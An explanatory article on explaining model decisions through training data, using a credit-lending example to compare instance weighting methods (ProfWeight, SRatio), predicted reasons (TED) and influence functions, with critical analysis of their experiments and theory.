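# Explaining a model's decisions through its training data: weighted examples and explanations learned with the labels

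## What a training set can contribute to an explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that tries to give people reasons for a model's outputs. Many of its methods examine a finished model, for instance by changing an input slightly and observing how the output changes. Explanations can also draw on the training set, which is the set of past cases the model learned from. A developer can make some of those cases count for more than others, so that a model small enough for people to read becomes more accurate. People can write a reason beside each past decision, and a model can then learn to output reasons along with decisions. An investigator can also trace a single output of a finished model back to the past cases that shaped it.

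People call the result an explanation in all three situations, but it explains quite different things in each. A lender deciding on credit applications is a convenient example, because loan officers already give reasons for their decisions and US law regulates those reasons.

### Instances, loss and weights

The lender keeps an archive of past applications. Each application is an instance, made up of the features of a case (income, existing debt, months in the current job and so on) and a label, which here is the "approve" or "refuse" that an experienced loan officer chose. By convention we call that label correct, but a model trained on this archive learns to reproduce the officers' decisions, including the bad ones. A lender could instead use whether the borrower repaid as the label, and would get a different model.

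Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output for one instance is from the label. A common choice for classification is cross-entropy. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (van der Laan, 2026) defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. That probability is the model's confidence score. If the officer refused an application and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.2, it is about 1.61.

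Training then means searching a class of candidate models, say all decision trees with at most three levels, for the one with the smallest average loss over the n instances:

average loss = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₙ) / n

Every application counts equally in that average. Instance weights change this. If application i carries the weight wᵢ, training minimises

weighted loss = w₁ × loss₁ + w₂ × loss₂ + … + wₙ × lossₙ

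*Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) divides this sum by the total weight. When the weights are fixed, this does not change which model is best.

An invented archive of 100 applications shows what weights can do. Suppose the tree may contain only one test, and the loss is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. Twenty of the applications are hard because the officer's decision depended on some unusual circumstance.

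| Test in the tree | Errors on 80 ordinary applications | Errors on 20 hard applications | Total, equal weights | Total, hard applications at weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments above 40% of income | 2 | 10 | 12 | 4.5 |
| Less than a year in the job | 8 | 2 | 10 | 8.5 |

With equal weights, the job test scores best. Once the hard applications count for a quarter, the debt test does, although the resulting tree gets two more of the archive's applications wrong. A lender who weights the applications this way is assuming that the hard ones would have led the small tree to a pattern that does not hold for new applicants, and only an experiment can test that assumption.

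The tree here is a simple model, meaning one small enough for a person to read. A complex model, such as a deep neural network or 100 boosted trees whose outputs add up to one score, is more accurate but too large to read. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons to want a simple model anyway. Experts responsible for critical decisions often trust a type of model they have used for years. Companies may have too little data for a large network. Some devices, such as drones, lack the memory for one, so the paper also uses "simple" for small neural networks, even though nobody could read them.

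Byrd and Lipton (2018) explain in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* why weights matter most for models of low capacity. Such a model has to make errors somewhere, and the weights influence where. A deep network can often fit every training instance, so there may be no errors to trade off. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class counting up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data the effect had vanished for most of the ratios. Networks trained with different class weights made the same predictions on test images slightly more often (82%) than networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%), though the first figure is inflated relative to the second because it compares majority votes over nine runs each. A penalty on large parameters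 restored some of the effect.

Weights can also distort confidence scores. According to the formula in *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification*, the best achievable score for a label under weighted cross-entropy is that label's share of the total weight among cases with the same features. If officers refused 3 of every 10 applications with the same features, the best score for "refuse" is 0.3 with equal weights. Doubling the weight of refusals raises it to 6/13, or about 0.46. A weight that depends only on the features leaves the score at 0.3 because it cancels out of the fraction.

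### Three products from one archive

One applicant earns $3,000 a month, pays $1,400 a month on existing debts and started their current job eight months ago. The lender's complex model outputs "refuse".

The lender could train a shallow decision tree on the weighted archive. Suppose the tree refuses the applicant because their debt payments are above 40% of income and they have been in their job for less than a year. That path through the tree is easy to follow and fully explains the tree's output, but it doesn't explain the complex model's. In ProfWeight, the method of Dhurandhar and colleagues, the weights come from a neural network's confidence scores, but the tree still learns from the original labels, so both models may refuse this applicant on different grounds. The path fully explains the lender's decision if the lender uses the tree to make it, but not if the complex model still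 makes the decisions, because the tree then had no part in the refusal.

A predicted reason takes more preparation, because somebody has to attach an explanation to the instances in the archive. Hind, Wei and colleagues (2019) modelled their framework, Teaching Explanations for Decisions (TED), on how a supervisor trains a new loan officer. The supervisor goes through example applications, giving the right action for each and a reason, such as "insufficient salary" or "too much existing debt". A model that learns from such an archive outputs a label and a reason together, for example "refuse" and "existing debt too high". The reason is a prediction of what an annotator would have given for this application. Hind and colleagues write that TED "does not attempt to probe the reasoning process of a model"; their aim is to replicate the reasoning of a human expert in the field. The reason need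 not correspond to any particular feature, and one of their examples is "loan information is not trustworthy".

The lender could also list the past applications that most affected this refusal. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) aim to explain where a model came from by asking how an output would change if a given training instance had been absent. Removing an application amounts to setting its weight to zero, so the same weighted loss can be used to investigate a finished model. Retraining for every removal takes too long, so Koh and Liang estimate the change with influence functions, a technique from statistics. For this applicant, the list might include several old refusals of people with heavy debts and an old approval that pushed the score the other way. Without those applications, the model would have been different and might have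 approved this one. The list doesn't show which features of the new application mattered. It also differs from a list of the most similar past applicants, which a lender could find without using the model.

None of the three products displays the computation that led the complex model from this applicant's features to "refuse".

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing or if it matches what a person would say. It is faithful if it reports what determined the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate the two. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model's prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

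Suppose the lender uses the model with predicted reasons, and the model refused the applicant because of their postcode. Changing the postcode changes the output to "approve", while removing the debt changes nothing. The reason "Existing debt too high" is then plausible, since debt payments take 47% of this person's income and most loan officers would accept it, but it is not faithful. The model could well give this reason anyway, because it was trained to match the officers' written reasons, which are about debt and salaries. Jacovi and Goldberg make this point about systems in which a separate text generator learns from human explanations: plausibility dominates, and nothing guarantees faithfulness. TED has no separate generator, but the same problem seems to apply, since its training never checks the reason against whatever produced the label.

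An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible, and US credit rules provide for that. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the reasons a lender gives in a refusal notice must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender whose scoring system marked someone down for the age of a car has to say so, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with creditworthiness. The rule demands only modest faithfulness, because the lender need not say how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

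Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when much depends on it. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, whose results can vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

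### Who wants the explanation

Hind and colleagues distinguish four audiences: people who make decisions with a model's help, people affected by those decisions, regulators, and the system's developers.

A loan officer, as the decision maker, wants grounds for trusting or overruling a recommendation, stated in lending terms with little technical detail. The predicted reason suits this reader best, but it is also the kind of explanation that can most easily mislead a loan officer, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg give about the judge.

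The refused applicant wants to know whether the treatment was fair and what would have to change. A short predicted reason is in a suitable form and resembles the reasons lenders already give. The sample refusal notice in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists some two dozen, including "Excessive obligations in relation to income". But the same appendix warns lenders that checking the closest reason on the list is not enough if it was not the factor they used. A tree that makes the decisions itself would serve this applicant better, because the path to the refusal shows which conditions led to it and which of them to change. Colorado law has a different requirement. From January 1, 2027, banks there must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).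 The right to correction suggests that this means the customer's own record and not the training set.

Regulators care about the whole pattern of decisions. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a readable tree makes the decisions, an examiner can look for such a record in its branches. Hind and colleagues suggest that TED helps with audits too, because the annotators will have listed every reason the system can give for a refusal. But that list would not expose a proxy, because no annotator writes "lives in the wrong district" as a reason.

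For developers, the list of influential applications is the most useful of the three, and Koh and Liang propose it for debugging models and finding errors in datasets. If a clerk once entered "refuse" where the officer had approved, the list can lead a developer to that entry, whereas a predicted reason cannot. The list does not meet other needs developers have, such as knowing where a model is more or less confident, which Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2020) mention in *AI Explainability 360*.

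### Where AI Explainability 360 places the methods

AI Explainability 360 is an open-source toolkit from IBM Research, where ProfWeight and TED also originated. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) sorts explanation methods with a small decision tree. The tree separates static explanations from interactive ones, explanations of data from explanations of a model, and local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. It also separates post-hoc methods, which are applied after training, from models that are readable or generate their own explanations.

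TED falls under the branch "static, model, local, self-explaining". A self-explaining model generates explanations of its outputs but need not be readable. Influential training instances fall under "static, model, local, post-hoc, samples", along with methods that merely find similar instances. For the applicant who wants to know what to change, the paper recommends a contrastive method, which looks for small changes to the features that would alter the output, rather than any of the three products.

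The toolkit's code puts TED in a different category, "directly interpretable", next to rule learners whose output people can read. A footnote explains that the code is older than the taxonomy and uses the phrase to mean only that no surrogate model is involved. A developer choosing methods by browsing the code could easily assume that a TED classifier is also readable, but it can be a neural network or a random forest.

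ProfWeight's classification is harder to defend. Arya and colleagues put it under static, model, global, post-hoc, surrogate, and the OECD's *AI Explainability 360* catalogue entry also lists it as a global post-hoc explanation. Arya and colleagues define a surrogate as a second model that approximates a more complex one, and in their example a bank executive uses ProfWeight to interpret a model already in operation. But they say only that retraining the simple model on the weighted instances will probably improve its performance. That training does not push the tree to imitate the network. They also offer the executive a rule learner that is meant to imitate the complex model and trains on its predictions. Before presenting a ProfWeight tree as an explanation of the network, the lender would have to measure the tree's fidelity, the share of applications on which the two give the same output.

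## Weighting examples by a neural network's confidence

ProfWeight uses an accurate neural network to improve a simple model, transferring only a weight for each training instance. Dhurandhar and colleagues derive that weight from how early and how strongly the network's layers favour the instance's correct label. An ordinary training algorithm then uses the weights, so the simple model can be of any type whose training algorithm accepts them.

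### Probes and confidence profiles

Each layer of a deep network transforms the output of the layer before, and only the last layer gives a probability for every label. ProfWeight gets probabilities from earlier layers by attaching probes, which are linear classifiers. A probe multiplies a layer's output by a matrix, adds a constant for each label, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Training a probe changes only its own matrix and constants, not the network, so the probe's accuracy shows how well a linear classifier can predict the label from what the network has computed up to that layer.

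The procedure goes like this:

1. Train the network and freeze it.
2. Attach a probe to each chosen layer, or block of layers, and train the probes on the network's own training data.
3. Train the simple model with equal weights and note its error rate.
4. Keep only the probes whose error rate is lower than the simple model's by at least a margin α.
5. For every instance in the simple model's training set, collect the confidence scores that the remaining probes give to the correct label, and turn them into one weight.
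6. Train the simple model again with these weights.

Dhurandhar and colleagues call the sequence of scores for one instance, from the early probes to the late ones, its confidence profile. In their example of handwritten digits, even the early probes give "4" a high probability when the 4 is neatly written. When it is badly written, the score stays low until the last layers or never rises. Each score is the probability of the label recorded in the data, even where a probe favours another label. If a clerk typed "refuse" for an application that the loan officer had approved, and every probe gives "approve" a probability near 1, the entry's weight will be close to zero.

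The margin α determines which probes are used. Probes on the first few layers may do little better than guessing, and Dhurandhar and colleagues want to exclude any that perform worse than the simple model being trained. A larger α removes more of the early probes. When only the network's own output remains, an example's weight is the network's confidence score for the correct label. The researchers call this last-layer weighting ConfWeight and treat it as both a special case of the full method and a competitor to it.

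### From a profile to a weight

The simpler of the two weight rules takes the average of the k remaining scores:

wᵢ = (cᵢ₁ + cᵢ₂ + … + cᵢₖ) / k

Dhurandhar and colleagues call this rule "AUC", for the area under the profile's curve. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper found the name very confusing, because AUC normally means the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks cases.

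Suppose three probes remain, and two loan applications have these profiles:

| Application | First probe | Second probe | Last probe | Weight from the average | Weight from the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.947 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Suppose a small tree sends one application like A, which the officer approved, to the same endpoint as three like B, which the officer refused. The tree outputs the label with the larger total weight there. With equal weights, that label is "refuse", by 3 to 1. With last-layer weights, it is still "refuse", by 1.80 to 0.99. With averaged weights, the three refusals total 0.90 and the approval 0.947, so the tree outputs "approve" and gets three of the four applications wrong. This helps only if the three refusals are a poor guide to new applicants.

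These weights depend on the label as well as the features, so they also distort the simple model's confidence scores. Suppose again that officers refused 3 in 10 of a group of applications with identical features, and that the network's scores match those shares. Each refusal then has weight 0.3 and each approval 0.7, so the simple model's best score for "refuse" falls from 0.3 to 0.9/(0.9 + 4.9), or about 0.16. A reweighted tree will therefore tend to look more certain than the archive justifies.

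The second rule learns the weights. A small neural network takes an instance's profile as input and outputs its weight, and training alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, the algorithm fits the simple model. With the simple model fixed, it adjusts the weight network to reduce

weighted loss + γ × (mean weight − 1)²

Without the second term, the best solution would be to set every weight to zero, since that makes the weighted loss zero. γ controls how heavily the term penalizes a mean weight other than 1. Even with a mean of 1, the algorithm can lower the loss by moving weight from instances the simple model gets wrong to instances it already gets right. This shift is limited because instances with the same profile must have the same weight and a further penalty keeps the weight network's parameters small. A referee asked whether some weights might become too high, which seems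 a fair concern about this rule but not about the average, where no weight can exceed 1.

### Why hard cases count for less

Boosting, the best-known way of reweighting instances, does the reverse. It trains a series of weak models, gives more weight to the instances that earlier ones got wrong, and combines all of them. Later models can then correct the errors of earlier ones, but a lender who wants a single readable tree has no later models to correct its errors. Dhurandhar (2018), in *Interpretability and performance*, adds that "hard" means hard for a weak model in boosting, but hard for an accurate model in ProfWeight. Labels that an accurate network cannot predict are close to random, so a small model is unlikely to predict them.

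That argument covers only some of the instances with low weights. Application B scores 0.60 at the last probe, so its label is not random, but the network needs most of its layers to reach that score. ProfWeight's average does not distinguish cases like this, which follow a complicated rule, from cases with random labels. Giving random labels less weight should help almost any model, but doing the same to the complicated cases is a sacrifice that makes sense only because the simple model cannot be made larger.

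Curriculum learning also favours easy instances, but only at the start of training. It presents harder ones later, usually in an order that a person has chosen, and the model may grow during training. ProfWeight uses one set of instance weights throughout and keeps the model's size fixed.

Independent work supports favouring easy instances when a model is small. Le Roux (2016), in *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers*, points out that under cross-entropy, badly classified instances strongly influence training although they hardly affect the error rate. An instance whose correct label has a score of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while one with a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.9, but with two labels each counts as one error. A model with limited capacity uses some of it to move the first instance slightly closer to the boundary when it could have classified the second correctly. Zhao, Yang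 and colleagues (2021), in *Well-Classified Examples are Underestimated in Classification with Deep Neural Networks*, extend the argument to deep networks and add a bonus to the loss for well-classified instances.

One of the referees could just as easily imagine that a simple model should get the hard examples, because they mark the boundary between labels more precisely. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) describes methods of both kinds. Boosting and focal loss, a type of loss function, emphasise hard instances. Self-paced learning, which starts with instances of low loss, and robust losses, which are meant for data with outliers and noise, favour easy ones. *Learning to Reweight with Deep Interactions* (2020) shows that favouring easy instances can raise error substantially. On a benchmark of small photographs, self-paced learning raised the error of one network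 from 7.22% to 11.48% and of another from 6.38% to 11.06%, and left a third almost unchanged. Focal loss reduced the error of the first two slightly and raised that of the third. The networks were large, and self-paced learning measures difficulty by the model's own current loss, so the result does not carry over directly to a small tree with weights from a better model, but it does mean that the choice needs testing on each problem.

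The method uses several probes because the scores from a very accurate network's last layer hardly differ between instances. If nearly all its scores for the correct label lie between 0.97 and 0.99, nearly all the weights are within about 2% of each other, and training with them is almost the same as training without weights. Calibration, which adjusts scores so that labels with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, would not help much. Dhurandhar and colleagues note that most of a highly accurate model's scores would still be high. Scores on the network's own training data are likely to be even more uniform, because the network has learned those labels. The earlier probes are less accurate, and their scores vary more.

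### The importance-sampling argument

Importance sampling corrects for a sample that differs from the population of interest. If young applicants make up 10% of an archive and 20% of future applicants, each young applicant in the archive gets a weight of 2. Dhurandhar and colleagues use this kind of argument to justify the penalty in their learned rule.

They assume two labels that are equally common among the test cases. P(x|y) is the frequency of the features x among test cases with label y. Ordinary training leaves the simple model with a high error rate, and they reinterpret that model as the best possible classifier for some other, imaginary population in which the features have frequencies P_M(x|y). The ideal weight would then be

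w(x, y) = P(x|y) / P_M(x|y)

P_M is unknown, so the argument covers every candidate M′ in the class of simple models, each with weights P/P_M′. A theorem is supposed to show that if a candidate's weights have a mean of 1 under P_M, they must be the ideal weights. The weighted simple model would then reach the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on the test cases.

This argument has several weaknesses. Its last step needs a class of models that includes the best possible classifier, but if small trees could match that classifier, the complex model would be unnecessary. ProfWeight computes its weights from probe scores, which are not part of the argument and need not equal any ratio of frequencies. The theorem itself does not hold in general. Its proof does not rule out a second solution, equal weights of 1, which also have a mean of 1. If a feature has three or more values, there can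 be other solutions too. Let the test frequencies of three values be 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and let P_M be 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The ideal weights are then 1/2, 3/2 and 3/2. A candidate with frequencies of 1/3 each gives the weights 3/4, 3/2 and 3/4, whose mean under P_M is 3/8 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1. The penalty is a sensible guard against weights of zero, but it does not lead to the ideal weights. The referee with the opposite intuition about hard examples also found the theory not very convincing, and thought that the support for the method came mostly from the experiments.

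### Small networks on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a public benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, with 15 blocks on 30,000 of the images. They attached 18 probes, whose accuracy on new images rose from 29.8% at the first to 66.1% at the tenth and 84.5% at the last, which matched the full network's accuracy. The simple models were networks with 3, 5, 7 or 9 of the same blocks, about a fifth to two thirds of the large network's size. They were trained on another 20,000 images, weighted using the fourteenth and later probes, and tested on 9,500 images. Each accuracy below is the mean of about four runs.

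| Blocks in the small network | Equal weights | Last-layer weights | ProfWeight, average | ProfWeight, learned | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.15% | 76.27% | 76.56% | 77.52% | 65.84% |
| 5 | 75.78% | 78.54% | 79.25% | 78.24% | 70.09% |
| 7 | 78.76% | 81.46% | 81.34% | 80.16% | 73.40% |
| 9 | 79.90% | 82.09% | 82.42% | 81.65% | 77.30% |

Weighting improved accuracy at every network size, but the earlier probes contributed little. Last-layer weights alone added between 2.2 and 3.1 points. Averaging over several probes added at most another 0.7 points and slightly lowered the accuracy of the 7-block network. The learned weights did best for the smallest network but worse than last-layer weights for the other three. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the last layer did well here because the large network was not very accurate, so its scores still varied.

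The division of the images complicates the comparison. A weighted network benefits indirectly from all 50,000 labelled images, because the large network learned from the other 30,000, while the network with equal weights has only its 20,000. A referee thought that the smaller dataset set the simple model up for failure. The split does resemble one situation the method is meant for, in which a company has little data but can use a model that someone else trained on more. The comparison does not include a small network trained on all 50,000 images, which a developer who holds them all would want to see.

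The weights still mattered after 500 passes through the data, which is also somewhat surprising because Byrd and Lipton saw the effect of class weights fade in networks that could fit every training instance. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found the same fading on CIFAR-10. Batch normalisation, a routine rescaling step inside many networks, may partly explain why the weights still mattered, since Byrd and Lipton also found that it restores some of the effect.

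### Was distillation a fair rival?

Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a large model's probabilities for all the labels. A photograph of a cat might get 0.85 for "cat" and 0.12 for "dog", and the small model learns from both numbers. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, distillation did worse than plain training at every size, by 7.3 points for the smallest network. Beating it there is therefore not much of an achievement, and distillation usually does far better. In *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2020), it raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.86% to 88.48%. In *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (Tang, Shivanna and colleagues, 2020), it raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, from 72.51% to 75.94%, slightly above that of the large network it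 had learned from.

Splitting the images between the networks probably explains much of the poor result. The large network was not trained on the 20,000 images used to train the small ones, and it misclassified 15.5% of them. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe distillation with the large network's probabilities as the only targets, so the small network learned to favour a wrong label for about 3,100 images. In ordinary distillation, both networks learn from the same images, and *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the large networks generally classify all their CIFAR training images correctly. Weighting avoids the problem because it keeps the correct labels, and it gives low weights to images the large network misclassifies.

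The temperature may have contributed to distillation's poor results. Distillation divides the network's scores by a temperature T before the softmax. Values above 1 even out the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them. Dhurandhar and colleagues tried seven values and chose 0.5 using 500 validation images. A value this low removes much of the information about second-best labels that distillation is supposed to pass on. Higher values did no better, though. For the 9-block network, test accuracy was 77.2% at 0.5, 68.0% at 10.5 and 75.1% at 40.5, always below the 79.9% of plain training. High temperatures shrink the training signal, and Tang and colleagues multiply it by T² to compensate. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that weighting beats distillation done well.

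The two methods are also more closely related than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues show that distillation gives more influence to instances where the large network is more confident of the correct label. This is its main effect when there are only two labels, such as "approve" and "refuse", but with more labels it has other effects too. On CIFAR-100, they tested a version that keeps the large network's score for the correct label and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the others. It reached 75.08% accuracy, compared with 73.87% when every label was softened by the same amount. The confidence scores for individual instances therefore added about 1.2 points, and the information about which labels resemble each other added another 0.9.

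Weighting alone has worked less well in another study. Furlanello and colleagues trained four networks with the correct labels, weighting each example by the highest probability that an earlier network of the same design had given to any label. Compared with that earlier network, two improved by 0.3 to 0.4 points, one stayed the same and one got 0.25 points worse. Distillation improved all four by 0.8 to 1.3 points.

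As a further control, Gu and colleagues shuffled the confidence weights among the instances in each training batch, so that the weights no longer had anything to do with their instances. Their eight-layer network reached 86.86% with equal weights, 87.03% with the real confidence weights, 87.22% with random numbers and 87.41% with the shuffled weights. The order was much the same for a six-layer network, except that random weights barely beat equal ones. They conclude that the large network's confidence was not what helped, and that uneven weights from any source may assist the search for good parameters.

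This may not hold for ProfWeight, because both studies used the highest probability, even when it belonged to a wrong label, while ProfWeight uses the score for the correct label. ProfWeight's gains on CIFAR-10, three to four points, were also several times larger. But a run with shuffled weights would have taken little compute, and without one it is hard to say how much of the gain came from knowing which images were hard.

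### The chip factory

The other experiment in the 2018 paper involved a readable model. In a semiconductor plant, an etching process removes metal from wafers, the discs that carry the chips. Measuring how much metal is removed requires expensive tools and slows production, so the engineers wanted to predict whether the amount would be below, within or above specification. They had 5,104 measurements for each of 100,023 wafers, including acid concentrations, gas flows, pressures and the time since the last cleaning. The first 70% of the wafers were used for training and the most recent 30% for testing.

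A network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units each was right about 91.2% of the test wafers. The engineer responsible preferred decision trees.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.2% |
| Tree, equal weights | 74.3% |
| Tree, distillation (best of ten temperatures) | 75.6% |
| Tree, last-layer weights | 77.1% |
| Tree, extracted from the network by another method | 77.5% |
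| Tree, ProfWeight with averaged scores | 87.3% |
| Tree, ProfWeight with learned weights | 87.4% |

ProfWeight closed about three quarters of the gap between tree and network. In contrast to CIFAR-10, the last layer contributed 2.8 points here and the earlier probes another 10. This fits the explanation about accurate networks. The network was more than 90% accurate and had apparently learned from the same wafers as the tree, so its final scores for them were probably close to uniform.

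Dhurandhar and colleagues then gave the engineer a list of the improved tree's most important features, including certain pressures and the time since the last cleaning. Dhurandhar, writing for IBM, describes the results as actionable. Whether such a list also describes the network depends on the tree's fidelity to the network, which accuracy does not measure.

This is the strongest result for the method, and it comes from one proprietary dataset, split once into training and test data. Splitting by time is the right choice for a factory that wants to predict future wafers, but one referee worried that it could introduce a bias when one of the features is a measure of time. Another wanted results on more datasets. The plant's data are not public, so outsiders cannot check either point.

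### Replications and later relatives

No independent replication of ProfWeight seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, nor any new comparison that includes it. The closest thing to a second test is *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss, 2020), by three of the four original researchers. It repeats the CIFAR-10 figures and adds six small public datasets, on which the complex models are 100 boosted trees or a random forest, which also combines many trees. ProfWeight needs a neural network, so on these datasets they could test only weighting by the complex model's final confidence. This did little for a single decision tree, whose error rate changed by less than 0.6 points in nine of twelve comparisons. The largest improvement was 1.6 points, on ovarian cancer data, and the largest deterioration was 1.7, on heart disease data.

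*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) supports one part of the idea, the use of inner layers. It trained probes on seven language models of different sizes to judge whether statements were true, and the best single layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network. In ProfWeight's image network, by contrast, the probes became more accurate all the way to the last layer, so any benefit from the earlier probes came from their scores varying more.

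Some distillation methods now also use confidence weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Dual-Student Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Image Classification* (2025) gives less weight to images about which the large network is uncertain. The average weight was 0.816, and according to the paper, the mechanism would have had limited effect if the large network had been unsure about most images. *Enhancing Automatic Chord Recognition via Pseudo-Labeling and Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which concerns software that identifies chords in music, ignores moments where the large network's highest probability is below 0.1 and gives full weight to those between 0.1 and 0.9. Above 0.9 the weight declines to 0.2, because overconfident predictions can push the small model towards the most common chords. ProfWeight, by contrast, gives its largest weights to such high-confidence cases, including many that the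 simple model would have got right anyway.

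## Weights that use the simple model's own errors, and learned sampling

ProfWeight ranks training instances by how well a neural network handles them. The simple model affects that ranking only through the choice of probes. In 2020 Dhurandhar and colleagues published SRatio, a second method that also uses the simple model's own confidence score for each instance. The complex model in SRatio can be a neural network, boosted trees or a random forest.

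### Dividing by the simple model's confidence

SRatio begins in the same way as ProfWeight, by training the simple model with equal weights and keeping only the versions of the complex model that beat it by a chosen margin. For a neural network, the versions are its probes. The weight of instance i is then

wᵢ = (average confidence of the kept versions in the correct label) / (simple model's confidence in the correct label)

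If this ratio exceeds a cap, β, the algorithm replaces it with zero. The simple model then trains a second time, with these weights.

In the example below the cap is 5. A and B are the two loan applications from the ProfWeight example, and C is new.

| Application | Complex model's average | Simple model's score | Ratio | SRatio weight | ProfWeight weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.947 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.947 |
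| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 0 | 0.60 |

ProfWeight gives the largest weight to A, then C, then B, whereas SRatio gives the largest weight to B and discards C. SRatio favors instances on which the complex model does better than the simple one, but not too much better. An instance's absolute difficulty matters much less. A and B get similar weights under SRatio, even though A is easy for both models and B is hard for both.

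Capping the ratio for C amounts to guessing that the complex model has found something in this application that a tree this small probably cannot represent. But the cut-off is abrupt. If the tree had given C's label a score of 0.125, the ratio would have been 4.8 and C would have had by far the largest weight of the three. A slightly different first tree can therefore move an instance's weight from one extreme to the other.

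SRatio also protects less against mistyped labels than ProfWeight does, because the simple model may well give such a label a low score too. If both models give the label a score of 0.02, the ratio is 1 and the mislabeled example gets full weight.

The denominator matters only if the simple model makes errors on its own training data. A tree's confidence score for a label is normally the share of training instances at an endpoint that have that label. If the tree grows until every endpoint contains a single label, all these scores are 1, and SRatio's weight is the complex model's average.

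### Graded classifiers for trees

Unlike a neural network, an ensemble of trees has no layers to which a developer can attach probes. Dhurandhar and colleagues generalise the idea to "graded classifiers", a series of versions of the complex model, each more accurate than the last.

Boosted trees already provide the series, because each tree corrects the sum of the trees before it. The first 10 trees can be one version, the first 50 another and all 100 the last. If these versions score the correct label for an application at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.90, the average is 0.60. Trees in a random forest train independently and have no natural order, so the method sorts them by accuracy and forms progressively larger groups.

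Partial ensembles serve the same purpose as probes, because their scores differ more between instances than those of the complete ensemble. They also take less compute than probes, because the trees are already trained. The first groups may be of little use, because boosting usually moves in small steps and the scores after a few trees are all close to the starting value. The accuracy margin should remove most of these groups.

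### What the lemma proves

The paper offers a lemma in support of the weights. The lemma bounds the simple model's loss, although the abstract describes the result as a bound on the complex model's loss. The weights in the lemma are ratios, with any ratio below 1 raised to 1 and any ratio above β lowered to β.

The bound is easy to derive. Cross-entropy is never negative, so multiplying an instance's loss by a number of at least 1 cannot make it smaller:

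lossᵢ ≤ wᵢ × lossᵢ, if wᵢ ≥ 1

Averaging both sides over the training set gives

average loss ≤ average of (wᵢ × lossᵢ)

A simple model with a low weighted loss must therefore have an unweighted loss at least as low. This argument does not depend on the ratio. Random weights between 1 and 5 also satisfy the inequality, and equal weights of 1 give the tightest bound, so the lemma is no reason to prefer SRatio to ordinary training.

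The algorithm doesn't use the lemma's weights. Its weights have no minimum of 1, and it gives large ratios a weight of zero, while the lemma gives them β. The three applications show how much these differences matter.

| Application | Simple model's loss | Weight in the lemma | Weight in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.39 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 3.00 | 5 | 0 |

The unweighted average loss is 1.48. The average rises to 5.56 with the lemma's weights but falls to 0.57 with the algorithm's, so the bound fails for the algorithm's weights. The lemma also gives the most weight to application C, which the algorithm drops. Dropping C may still be better for a small tree, but only experiments can support that choice.

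### How much SRatio improves accuracy

The tests on the paper's six small public datasets paired each of the two kinds of tree ensemble with two kinds of simple model, a decision tree and a support vector machine, for a total of 24 comparisons. SRatio had the lowest error outright in 14 of them and tied for the lowest in the other 10. The other methods compared included weighting by the complex model's final confidence, which had done little to improve single trees.

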